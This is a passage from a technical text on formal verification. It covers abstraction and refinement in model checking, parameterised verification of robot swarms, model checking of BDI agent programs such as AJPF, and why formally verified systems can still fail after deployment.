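A TLA+ property must hold for each run separately, and Wayne (September 2026) lists several kinds of claim that this rules out. A property cannot directly express that something is possible, such as that a player can win a game. It also cannot express hyperproperties, which include many security requirements and all statistical ones, such as a limit on the 95th-percentile response time. Claims about the state space as a whole are excluded too, such as that there is only one path from one state to another.

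TLA+ safety properties concern single states or single steps, so they cannot directly express that pressing "delete" and then "undo" restores the original text, or that a computer turns on within ten steps of someone pressing the power button. TLA+ also cannot handle properties of real time or floating-point arithmetic.

Engineers can work around several of these limits. To show that a player can win, they can use TLC to check that the player never wins, and the counterexample is then a winning run. For "delete" and "undo", Wayne suggests a history variable, which turns the requirement into an invariant. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* uses self-composition for a class of hyperproperties that includes the security conditions familiar from earlier work. Wayne's example of a hyperproperty is that a phone never uses more energy in energy-saving mode than it would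 in normal mode. A model for this would contain two phones, one in each mode, that receive the same sequence of button presses. The invariant would be that the phone in energy-saving mode has used no more energy than the other.

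## Smaller models and the properties they preserve

One phone may already have too many states for a model checker, and modelling two side by side makes this state explosion worse. Engineers therefore often check a smaller model that leaves out detail. Whether a result carries over to the larger model depends on the property and on how they left the detail out.

The standard framework comes from Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, who built the smaller model directly from a program without ever examining the full one. An *abstraction* is a function h that maps each state of the original, or *concrete*, model to an abstract state. Hiding makes steps invisible, whereas h merges states. Two rules define the abstract model:

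- An abstract state a is initial if h(s) = a for some concrete initial state s.
- There is an abstract step a → b if there is a concrete step s → t with h(s) = a and h(t) = b.

One concrete step is enough to create an abstract step, so the abstract model is an *over-approximation* that allows every behaviour of the concrete model, and usually more.

### A drone with three battery levels

Suppose a drone's battery holds 100 units and each step of flight uses one. The concrete model records the charge b and the number of steps d that the drone needs to get home. The drone takes off with at least 20 units and works up to ten steps from home. When the charge reaches 19, it heads home, and d falls by one per step until the drone lands at d = 0. A crash is a state with b = 0 and d > 0. No run reaches this state, because the drone lands at most ten steps after it heads home, with at least nine units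 left.

Now let h keep only the battery level while the drone is flying: *ok* for 20 or more, *low* for 1 to 19, and *empty*. Together with *landed*, this reduces more than a thousand combinations of b and d to four abstract states. But the abstract model has a step from *low* to *empty*, because a drone with one unit left and five steps to go would crash. No concrete run reaches that situation, but the second rule still includes the step. The checker therefore reports a crash along the path *ok*, *low*, *empty*. A counterexample that matches no concrete run is called *spurious*.

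### What carries over

If the abstract model had reached no crash, the concrete model would also have been safe. Suppose a concrete run s₀ → s₁ → … → sₖ ends in a bad state. The first rule ensures that h(s₀) is initial, and the second ensures an abstract step from each h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁). As long as h never merges a bad state with a good one, h(sₖ) is bad too, so every concrete error also appears in the abstract model.

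The argument does not work for claims that something is possible, because an abstract run can enter *ok* through one concrete state and leave it through another. The drone's abstract model has a step from *ok* to itself, so it contains a run in which the drone flies forever on a good battery.

*Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) sorts properties by whether they concern every run or some run, here with the drone as the example:

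| | Every run | Some run |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The drone never crashes | The drone can keep its battery at *ok* for ever |
| Liveness | The drone eventually lands | The drone can reach home |

An over-approximation can prove the properties in the "every run" column and disprove those in the other column. Some requirements combine both kinds of property, such as "in every reachable state, it is possible to reach a reset". An over-approximation cannot prove this requirement, because the path to the reset may exist only in the abstract model.

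Knowledge follows the same pattern because it depends on all the reachable states that look the same to an agent, so extra states can only reduce what the agent knows. If h also keeps states that look alike to an agent looking alike after they are merged, a claim that the agent knows something carries over from the abstract model to the concrete one. A claim that the agent does not know something may not carry over, so an over-approximation could make the dining cryptographers look anonymous when they are not.

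An *under-approximation* contains only some of the concrete runs, so any error in it is real. If it contains no error, one of the omitted runs may still contain one. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, describe the wrong results from both kinds of approximation as one-sided, with over-approximations producing only false alarms and under-approximations only false assurances.

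### Refining the drone, and a headwind

The false alarm arose because *low* covers both drones that have enough charge to get home and drones that don't. We can split *low* according to whether b ≥ d. A drone that has just turned home has 19 units of charge and at most ten steps to go, so it enters the state with enough charge. Each further step lowers both b and d by one, so b ≥ d stays true until the drone lands. A drone can crash only if it takes a step from b = 1 with d at least 2, and b ≥ d rules that out. The refined model has five states, and the crash state is unreachable.

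Now suppose a headwind doubles the real drone's consumption. The drone turns home when it is ten steps away and has 19 units left. After nine steps it has one unit, but the last step needs two, so it crashes just short of home.

The proof about the refined model still correctly shows that the concrete model never crashes, but the concrete model doesn't include wind. The abstract model takes all its steps from the concrete one, so refining it further could not have revealed the problem. The engineer has to add wind to the environment, for example by letting each step use either one or two units of charge. The checker would then find the crash, and the engineer could make the drone turn home as soon as its charge falls below 22. It would turn with at least 20 units, enough for ten steps against the wind.

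### Refinement as an algorithm

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the search for a suitable abstraction. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Build a first abstraction from the conditions in the program and the specification, merging values that no condition distinguishes.
2. Check the abstract model. If the property holds, stop, because it holds for the concrete model too.
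3. Otherwise take the abstract counterexample a₁, …, aₙ and try to follow it in the concrete model. Let S₁ be the concrete initial states that h maps to a₁, and let each Sᵢ₊₁ be the states that h maps to aᵢ₊₁ and that some state in Sᵢ can reach in one step. If no set is empty, the counterexample is real, so report it and stop.
4. If Sᵢ₊₁ is the first empty set, split aᵢ so that the states in Sᵢ are separate from those that have a step into aᵢ₊₁. Return to step 2.

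For the drone's false alarm, S₁ contains every flying state with a charge of at least 20. S₂ contains only states with b = 19, and none of them has a step to *empty*, so S₃ contains no states. The algorithm must therefore separate the states with b = 19 from those with b = 1 and d at least 2. The condition b ≥ d does this. Splitting off b = 19 from all lower charges would also work, but the next round would then produce a false alarm through b = 18.

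Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new states is NP-hard, so their tool uses a fast method that may create more states than necessary. The procedure still ends for any finite system, because in the worst case it splits the abstract states until each one represents a single concrete state.

Liveness counterexamples are loops. If a traffic light cycles through red, green and yellow, and h merges green and yellow into "go", the abstract light can stay on "go" forever, although the real light cannot. The algorithm tests an abstract loop by repeating it until some concrete state would have to recur. It guarantees either a proof or a real counterexample for any property that must hold on every run and whose counterexamples are paths or loops.

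In experiments, the method cut the time to check ten properties of a computer bus from 2,343 seconds to 546. The largest case was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. Fujitsu's engineers had already reduced its description by hand from 61,500 lines to about 10,600, but two leading model checkers still could not handle it. The new tool abstracted 144 variables, needed three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

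### Symmetry, independent steps and bounded searches

*Symmetry reduction* applies when agents run the same program and nothing depends on their names. Swapping two such agents produces a state with the same possible futures, so the checker explores only one state from each group that differs only by such swaps. Ten agents with ten local states each have 10¹⁰ combinations, but only 92,378 if the checker just counts how many agents are in each local state. The reduction preserves every temporal property that treats the agents alike, including claims that something is possible. It doesn't apply directly to the contest team's map-merging protocol, because the priority rule favours some agents over others.

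*Partial-order reduction* takes advantage of steps that do not affect each other. If two agents each update their own memory, the result is the same whichever goes first, so the checker needs to follow only one order. Two agents with ten independent steps each have 184,756 possible orders, which together pass through 121 states, while a single order passes through 21.

The reduction can preserve deadlocks, and properties of single runs that don't count steps or depend on the order of the merged steps. If A is required to report before B, the checker has to explore both orders of those reports. It must also avoid postponing an agent's step forever, or it might miss an error that follows that step. Claims about which choices remain open, such as those that branching bisimulation preserves, need stricter conditions.

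*Bounded model checking* examines all runs up to a fixed length k, often by turning the question into a logical formula for a solver. It is an under-approximation because it leaves out longer runs. A drone that takes off with 100 units and uses at most two per step cannot run out before step 50, so a search of 40 steps would miss the headwind crash. A bounded search that finds no violation proves an invariant if k is large enough to cover every reachable state.

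### An unlimited number of agents

A bound on the number of agents can hide faults too, as the single router did in the MongoDB model. *Parameterised verification* is the problem of deciding whether a property holds for every number of agents. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can solve this problem in general.

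A row of *n* identical agents can simulate a Turing machine on *n* tape cells if each agent stores one cell and passes control to its neighbours. Each row is a finite system that a model checker can search. But no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether the halting state is unreachable in rows of every length, because that is true exactly when the machine never halts.

Restricting how agents interact can make verification easier. When agents are indistinguishable, the number of agents in each local state determines the global state, and *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) notes that many verification problems then become decidable. These counts can still grow without limit, so some methods cap them.

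*Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2015) gives an example with ten agents and four local states. A step changes the number of agents in each state from (4, 0, 5, 1) to (6, 0, 3, 1). If the abstract model caps each count at 2, meaning "two or more", both become (2, 0, 2, 1). The abstract model can therefore repeat this step forever, although the real system would run out of agents to move. This is the same kind of false alarm as in the drone example, with agents in place of battery units.

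Another approach is to find a *cut-off*, a number *c* such that every system with at least *c* agents gives the same answer as the one with exactly *c*. It is then enough to check the systems up to size *c*. Kouvaros proves cut-off theorems for several restricted classes of agents. In one class, agents act alone, with all the others of their kind, or with everyone. The problem is decidable for this class, and the cut-off for a property about two agents of one kind is two. The class is narrow because no agent can interact with the environment individually.

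A second class allows such interaction, and the same small cut-off applies if the environment works like a shared resource that one agent uses at a time. Kouvaros's example is a tunnel shared by priority trains and normal trains. The property to check is that a train in the tunnel knows no other train is there. The cut-off is two trains of each kind, and the resulting model has 64 reachable states and takes less than a second to check. Without the theorem, checking 30 trains of each kind took 1,317 seconds, and the check for 40 of each did not finish within an hour.

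### A swarm that loses a robot

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives an automatic search for a cut-off for swarms outside these classes. It keeps the few robots that the property mentions and replaces all the others with one abstract robot, which records the set of local states that the others occupy. If the property holds in this over-approximation, it holds for every larger swarm. If not, the tool looks for a number *c* such that *c* real robots can match everything that *c* − 1 robots plus the abstract one can do, and extra robots can never block a step that all must take together. Such a *c* is a cut-off, but there may be no such number, in which case the search never ends.

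They applied the method to the *alpha algorithm*, which is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot with enough neighbours in range moves straight on. If it loses contact, it turns round, keeps going until it regains contact, and then makes a random 90-degree turn. The model used a radio range of one cell and a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap round. The requirement was that every robot knows it will be in contact infinitely often.

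The tool took about nine minutes to establish a cut-off of three robots. The three-robot model has 177,243 states, and checking it took 15 seconds. The requirement is true for two robots but false for one and for three. Because three is the cut-off, it is also false for every larger swarm.

In the failing run with three robots, two go east and one goes west. The lone robot loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, staying two cells behind them forever. If there are only two robots and they separate in this way, both lose contact, turn round and meet again. A test with two robots would therefore have missed this failure. The failure can still occur with more than three robots, because all the extra ones can travel with the pair.

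This last point depends on letting any number of robots share a cell. The model omits collision avoidance, which *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* includes in its description of the alpha algorithm. The result holds for any number of robots, but only in this one small arena. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combines formal models of the whole swarm with two levels of simulation and with real robots to relate formal results to physical swarms.

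Above a cut-off, adding robots does not change the verdict on any property of a given type. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio use a weaker requirement, a threshold above which the verdict on one particular property no longer changes. In the type of swarm they consider, adding robots can only add behaviour, so an algorithm can always compute this threshold. For the *beta algorithm*, another method of gathering robots on a 5 × 5 grid, the threshold is 16. They state that a check with 16 robots would return false, so no swarm of 16 or more is certain to settle into one permanent cluster with every robot knowing it.

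Lomuscio and Pirovano show in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that the general problem is again undecidable for swarms whose robots act with given probabilities, and they offer a partial procedure.

### Strategies need two approximations

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes showing that no number of agents can reach an unsafe state from showing that some agent has a strategy to prevent it. An ATL formula expresses that a group has *some* strategy that succeeds against *every* response. An over-approximation can make a positive answer wrong by giving the group actions it doesn't have, or a negative answer wrong by giving opponents actions they don't have.

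Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, therefore keep two versions of every action and step. The *may* version includes everything that might be possible, and the *must* version only what is certainly possible. The claim that a group has a successful strategy then gets one of three answers:

- **True**, if some strategy made of must-actions succeeds on every may-outcome.
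- **False**, if every strategy made of may-actions fails on at least one must-outcome.
- **Unknown**, in all other cases.

Suppose the drone can now choose at each step whether to fly home or keep working, while the wind determines whether the step uses one unit of charge or two. If *low* is a single abstract state, the abstract model doesn't determine whether a drone with a low battery can make sure it never crashes. That state covers some drones that are one step from home with plenty of charge and others that are about to crash.

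Splitting *low* into three parts produces all three answers. If b ≥ 2d, the answer is true, because flying home preserves this condition whatever the wind does. If b is at most 2 and d is at least 2, the answer is false, because a headwind empties the battery in one step whatever the drone does. For the remaining drones, the answer is unknown. In the concrete model, a constant headwind would crash them all, but after different numbers of steps, so the abstract model has no crash step guaranteed for all of them.

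Belardinelli and colleagues prove that every true or false answer carries over to the concrete model. They extended MCMAS to use the method and tested it on a scheduling problem, where it handled cases too large for existing tools. However, more merging produces more unknown answers. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) observes that an abstraction has to be very coarse to be effective, which can lose information about basic facts and which steps exist.

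## Checking agent programs instead of models of them

A model written by hand, like the CSP version of the contest team's Jason plans, takes time to produce and may not match the program. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) presents a checker for belief–desire–intention (BDI) programs. It runs the agent program itself in every way it can run, so nobody has to write a model of the agent. The engineer still has to describe everything outside the agent, and the value of the result depends largely on that description.

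### How a BDI program runs

Besides its beliefs, a BDI agent has *desires*, which are its long-term goals, and *intentions*, which are the goals it is pursuing now, together with the steps it has chosen for reaching them. In Gwendolen, a language designed for verification, a plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is a new belief or goal, the guard is a condition on what the agent currently believes and wants, and the body is a list of steps. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, control a simple unmanned aircraft with three plans, slightly shortened here:

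+!fly : true ← +airborne

+airborne : true ← fly_normally

+collision : B airborne ← evade

A plus sign adds a belief, and a plus sign with an exclamation mark adds a goal. B means "the agent believes". Under the third plan, an aircraft takes evasive action if it believes it is airborne and comes to believe a collision is ahead.

In each cycle, the interpreter that runs such a program reads the sensors and incoming messages and updates the agent's beliefs. It then selects an intention and a plan whose trigger and guard both match, and carries out the next step, which may change a belief, add a goal or call ordinary control code. An intention can change before the agent completes it. For example, if a cleaning robot intends to go to room 1 and vacuum it, but learns that room 1 is clean, a plan can replace both steps with the goal of finding a dirty room.

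### Running the interpreter in every possible way

The *Agent Infrastructure Layer* (AIL) is a set of Java classes for building interpreters for BDI languages. It provides ready-made data structures for beliefs, plans and intentions, along with common rules for the reasoning cycle. Dennis and colleagues used it to build an interpreter for one language in about a week and for another in two weeks. They also verified a system whose agents used three different languages.

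*AJPF* (Agent Java PathFinder) runs these interpreters inside Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. PathFinder executes Java code on its own virtual machine. Where a program could continue in several ways, because threads compete or because it uses a random value, PathFinder saves the state, follows one option and later returns to try the others. AJPF adds a language for properties, in which B f, G f and I f mean that an agent believes f, has f as a goal or intends f. A f means that the agent's action f was the last to change the environment, and P f means that f can be perceived in the environment. These combine with □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually").

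Suppose the property to check for the aircraft is □(B collision → ◇A evade): whenever the aircraft believes a collision is ahead, it eventually evades. The check then goes as follows:

1. AJPF finds the two basic statements in the property, "believes collision" and "has just evaded". For each one it creates an object inside PathFinder's virtual machine that can read the agent's data.
2. It builds an automaton for recognising violations, which here are runs where the aircraft believes a collision is ahead and never evades afterwards.
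3. PathFinder starts the interpreter. The aircraft adopts the goal of flying, believes it is airborne and flies normally.
4. The agent asks what its radar perceives. The environment, a short Java program, picks "collision" or "nothing" at random, so PathFinder saves the state and tries "collision" first.
5. After each reasoning cycle, the two objects record whether their statements are true. A second part of AJPF, running on the computer's ordinary and much faster virtual machine, numbers each new state and adds it to a graph with the recorded values.
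6. AJPF searches the graph and the automaton together. On this branch the third plan applies and the aircraft evades, so there is no violation.
7. PathFinder returns to the saved state and tries "nothing". The aircraft has no belief about a collision, so this branch satisfies the property too.

Recording values only at the end of a cycle reduces the number of states, but it misses any belief that appears and disappears within one cycle. The verification result also depends on the interpreter. Dennis and colleagues have not proved that their interpreters follow the languages' published definitions, and the deployed agent may behave differently if it runs on another interpreter.

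### From what happens to what the agent believes

The aircraft passes this check even if its radar is faulty. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, the radar detects only 90 per cent of collisions, so the aircraft evades a real one with probability 0.9. In the remaining cases, the program acts correctly given its beliefs, but the aircraft does not evade the collision.

Dennis and colleagues, in their 2013 work on autonomous systems, accept this limit and change the claim. Instead of □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", they propose to check

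□B_agent ¬bad

which they explain as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". In other words, the agent never knowingly brings about something bad. For liveness, ◇good becomes ◇B_agent good.

The formula and the explanation differ slightly. The formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, so an agent with no belief either way violates it. The explanation corresponds to □¬B_agent bad, which such an agent satisfies. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* uses this second version, the one that AJPF can express directly, because AJPF's language allows only simple statements without "not" after B.

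An agent that never looks for danger trivially satisfies the second version. Properties that link an action to a belief, such as "the car accelerates only if it believes that this is safe", are stricter.

Dennis and colleagues have several reasons for the change. In many autonomous systems the agent replaces a human pilot or operator, and a certifying authority wants to know whether it makes the decisions a person would make with the same information. Control engineers already have mathematical methods for the parts that steer and brake. Checking the whole system together usually requires a *hybrid automaton*, whose states contain equations for continuous motion, and checkers for these handle complicated decisions poorly. An agent has finitely many choices, but their physical effects can usually vary in infinitely many ways. Separating the agent from the world also makes assumptions about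 the world explicit, so users can read them.

The drawback is that any claim about external behaviour needs further premises about sensing and acting. Somebody has to justify those premises by other means, perhaps with monitors that test them while the system runs.

### Finding a person in the rubble

The search-and-rescue robot shows how much these premises add. On a 3 × 3 grid, AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been to every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

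- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never saw the person. By AJPF's result, it would believe it had visited every square, and by the second assumption, that belief would be true. It would therefore have shared a square with the person at some point and, by the first assumption, seen them, which is a contradiction. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the argument for this grid. The argument fails without the third assumption, because the person could crawl into a square that the robot has already searched.

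A second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues check each robot separately, in the assume-guarantee style. They prove that the searcher sends a message whenever it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter, after receiving such a message, eventually believes it has freed the person. If messages always arrive, these results together show that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes it has freed that person. A more realistic lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. Because the sensors may never report this, AJPF can prove only that this lifter will intend to free the person or already believe that the person is free.

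### Satellites

The satellite case is stronger evidence that the method is useful, because the programmers had not written the code with verification in mind. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch to a second fuel line if a thruster breaks. The programmers had already tested the code in simulation and on laboratory hardware, but AJPF revealed situations that the tests had missed, such as a thruster that breaks again after a successful repair, or a report of a broken thruster that arrives after the satellite has abandoned its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for these.

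| Property | Inputs that can vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | No faults | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if every fault is repairable | One thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | Any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | Reports from the satellites | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
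| After a square, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | Reports from the satellites | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

All five results assume that other parts of the system cooperate, for example that the planner always delivers a route or that every satellite eventually responds. For the last two rows, AJPF runs the leader alone instead of running five agents together. It feeds the leader every combination of messages that the satellites' code can send, so the checks do not cover corrupted messages or malicious agents.

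The environment also doesn't cover every possible timing of inputs. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so inputs change only when the agent acts. The check therefore omits runs in which a thruster breaks while the satellite is still choosing a plan.

Checking the real program still requires someone to write the property correctly. One requirement was that the leader never believes it has given a satellite two positions at once. The published formula requires that if satellite 1 is on the left, it is not both in the middle and on the right. A leader that gave satellite 1 both the left and middle positions would satisfy this formula.

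### Cruise control

In the third case, an agent drives a car at the speed limit while keeping its distance from the car in front. Other researchers had used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars obeying a certain distance rule never collide. AJPF established

□(A_car accelerate → B_car safe)

so the car accelerates only when it believes the rule allows it. In a version with several lanes, the car changes lane only when it believes that the lane is safe. The agent also follows the British rule of keeping left except to overtake, and the check confirms that this does not make it break the safety rule.

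AJPF receives "safe" as an input and does not calculate it. If the code that compares stopping distances left out the distance a car covers before its brakes respond, AJPF would return the same result and the cars could collide. The check does include some unlikely inputs, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once. Dennis and colleagues note that a broken sensor could report this.

### Vehicle platoons and time

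AJPF has no clock, and it is too slow to run a whole team of realistic agents. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, encountered both limits when verifying platoons, convoys in which each vehicle automatically follows the one in front. A vehicle that wants to join asks the leader. The leader tells another vehicle to open a gap and then gives permission. The joining vehicle changes lane, switches to automatic speed control, moves closer to the vehicle in front and switches to automatic steering.

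The verification used two checkers. AJPF ran a following vehicle's program and showed, among other things, that the vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. This took about 12 hours. Uppaal, a checker for automata with clocks, then examined a leader and three vehicles in under three seconds. It showed that a vehicle receives permission only after the gap has opened.

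A theorem combines the two kinds of result. Let A₁ and A₂ be the agent programs, V₁ and V₂ their vehicles, and C the communication between them. V₁′, V₂′ and C′ are versions without time limits, and A₁′ and A₂′ keep only the agents' inputs and outputs. Suppose that

- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ and V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ satisfy a property φₐ about beliefs and decisions, and
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ satisfies a property φₜ about timing.

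Then the full system V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ satisfies both. The first part works because removing time limits gives an over-approximation, in which "the message arrives within three seconds" becomes "the message eventually arrives". The second works because the programs have no timing of their own. The argument also depends on no property mixing the two, as "the agent believes this within five seconds" would.

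The weak point is the pair of automata A₁′ and A₂′, which Kamali and colleagues wrote by hand. They described their behaviour in temporal formulas and used AJPF to check the formulas on the real program. This is good evidence that the automata match the program, but it is not a proof.

Uppaal confirmed that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50, but the range for leaving does not match the durations given in the paper. Leaving consists of making space, which takes 5 to 15 seconds, and changing lane, which takes 15 to 25. By those figures, it should take 20 to 40 seconds. The published range would fit if making space took 15 to 25 seconds, so the checked model probably used different figures from the text.

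AJPF checked the same agent program that controls the vehicle, both in simulation and in the real vehicle under development. But that program lacks two procedures for handling communication delays, which are among the more dangerous things that can happen to a platoon. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary delay, and the other dissolves it after a permanent one. When the team added these procedures, AJPF could no longer verify anything.

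The first study also assumed that changing lane is safe. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) replaced this assumption with a controller for space. Each vehicle *reserves* its own length plus its braking distance. To change lane, it first *claims* space in the new lane, much like using a turn signal, and turns the claim into a reservation only if it decides that the move is safe. They reused the agent program with minor changes and did not repeat the earlier checks. Skipping those checks saves many hours, but it is justified only if the changes cannot affect the properties already checked.

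### Exporting the program to a faster checker

AJPF is slow mostly because it executes the program, and a single step of an agent can involve a great many Java instructions. On a program for two robots that collect and burn rubbish, AJPF took nine hours to explore 23,655 states, or about 1.4 seconds per state. Spin, a fast general-purpose model checker, explored 333,413 states of a translation of the program in 65 seconds.

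*Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* combines the two. AJPF runs the program once and writes out its graph of numbered states, and another checker tests the property on that graph. For six properties of a satellite leader, generating the graph took between 11 and 22 minutes, and Spin needed 4 to 24 seconds more. The method saves time when it checks several properties on one graph, but not when it checks a single property. The simplest property took 11 minutes 20 seconds in AJPF alone and 11 minutes 21 seconds in two stages. Spin could also handle the most complicated property, on which AJPF ran out of memory for its pending calls.

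Exporting also makes it possible to check new kinds of property. For the aircraft, AJPF labelled each branch of the graph with its likelihood, and PRISM, a checker for probabilities, then calculated the 0.9 figure. But Dennis and colleagues point out that AJPF can no longer stop early when a property is settled, and that a certifying authority may require separate approval of the second tool.

### Checking the language's rules instead of its interpreter

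Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues object in *CAN-verify* that checking an implementation shows how one interpreter behaves, which may differ from what the language's definition allows. For example, Gwendolen always takes the first applicable plan, whereas BDI languages usually permit any applicable plan. Their tool works from the formal rules of another language, CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation). It translates a program into *bigraphs*, which are diagrams of nested and linked nodes, and encodes CAN's rules as ways of rewriting these diagrams. BigraphER applies the rules in every possible order, and PRISM checks the result. Programmers can write simple requirements in a fixed form of English.

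One test program is a drone that analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. The dust task takes the memory first and later needs the storage, while the photo task takes them in the opposite order. If each takes its first resource before the other has finished, neither can continue. The tool reported that the mission sometimes fails, and doing the tasks one after the other solved the problem. Scale also limits this approach. For a robot that patrols a building, the time to build the model grew exponentially with the number of floors, from seconds to hours.

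In CAN's original rules, an agent believes an action has had its effect as soon as it acts. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues apply the effect to the environment instead, and the agent learns of it only when it next senses the environment. The environment is an explicit automaton that can also change by itself. In their example, a drone searches for an object, parks in harsh weather and returns to base once it has found the object. The requirement is that it never returns in harsh weather.

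The check found two ways to violate this. The object could appear while the drone was waiting out a storm, which completed the search goal and sent the drone home. The weather could also worsen just after a successful search. A corrected design passed, but the number of states rose from 167 to 282 and the build time from 54 to 129 seconds. Neither design guarantees that the mission will end, because the object may never appear.

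Archibald and colleagues' method covers only the environments that the automaton allows, although they describe it as covering all possible environments. In this automaton, harsh weather clears after the drone has waited. The drone also perceives its surroundings correctly, because the method does not yet support partial observation. AJPF's random inputs are cruder, but they can give the agent false information.

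### Proof for GOAL agents

In *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, Jensen replaces the search with deduction. GOAL is a BDI language whose rules have the form "if condition then action". Jensen translates each rule into a *Hoare triple* {φ} a {ψ}, which states that if φ is true before action a, ψ is true after it. For a robot that moves from room 0 to room 1, φ is "the agent believes it is in room 0 and not in room 1", and ψ is "the agent believes it is in room 1 and not in room 0".

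To prove that the agent gets from φ to ψ, one shows that every available action either preserves φ or brings about ψ, and that at least one action is certain to bring about ψ. A chain of such steps proves that an agent sent to fetch a red block eventually believes it has collected the block. In related work, Jensen formalises GOAL and this method in a proof assistant.

The translation is still partly manual. The proof also assumes that there is a single agent, that it starts with the whole map, and that actions are instantaneous and always have the same effect. The real agent detects where the blocks are only when it enters a room, so Jensen had to write their positions into its initial beliefs. Jensen concludes that removing these restrictions will probably require modelling the environment within the logic.

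## Why a deployed system can fail after its model passes

Checking an agent's real program removes one source of error, but the result still depends on how an engineer describes the sensors, the network and the other agents. People can rely on a verified system only if the model includes every run of the deployed system, the specification allows every run of the model, and the specification captures what people want. Each of the following faults violates one of these conditions.

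| What goes wrong | The claim that fails |
|---|---|
| The environment does something the model rules out | deployed system ⊆ model |
| The model merges steps that the code performs separately | deployed system ⊆ model |
| The model represents data differently from the code | deployed system ⊆ model |
| The real system has more agents, or less memory, than the model | deployed system ⊆ model |
| Unverified code around the verified part is wrong | deployed system ⊆ model |
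| The checker gives a wrong answer | model ⊆ specification |
| The property holds for a trivial reason, or is too weak | specification = intention |

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence about where failures occur comes from systems whose proofs cover running code as well as a design. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such research prototypes in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. IronFleet and Verdi use the agreement protocols Paxos and Raft, respectively, to make several servers behave like a single reliable one. Chapar is a data store that guarantees *causal consistency*, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

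In all three, a machine-checked proof covers the core of the server. The core accesses the disk and the network through a thin layer of ordinary code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the *shim layer*. The proof relies on assumptions about how this layer behaves.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation to find such assumptions. They then ran the servers with a tool that duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and injects system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the shim layers, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

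Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, despite searching for them specifically during more than eight months of work. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including etcd and ZooKeeper, contained 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But protocol code is notoriously difficult, so the absence of bugs there is good evidence that the proofs worked. The components that failed typically had only a few hundred lines.

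### What the network, the disk and the memory can do

Chapar's proof relies on an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchange updates over UDP, which can lose, duplicate and reorder messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a run that fails because of a duplicated message. Client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first update to client C's server a second time, and the server applies it, overwriting "Request" with "NA". C now sees the reply but not the request that caused it, which causal consistency forbids.

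Losing a single message also means that clients of the server that should have received it never see the update, and may never see later updates that depend on it. Chapar's proof is correct, but for a network that differs from the real one. Its developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model assumes, and suggested fixes such as adding acknowledgements or replacing UDP.

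Verdi's disk failures occurred because its developers treated several steps as one. They assumed that the server added an entry to its log in a single step, but a crash could interrupt the write and leave a partial entry. The server then crashed every time it tried to restart, until an administrator removed the fragment by hand. Verdi also saved a snapshot after every 1,000 events, but it discarded the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. If the server crashed between these two operations, it lost the data.

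Limits on size can cause errors in two ways. A model may have too few agents, like the MongoDB model with one router. Verdi had the opposite problem, because its proof allowed messages and memory of any size and a real computer does not. When a server comes back after a period offline, the leader sends it all the requests it missed:

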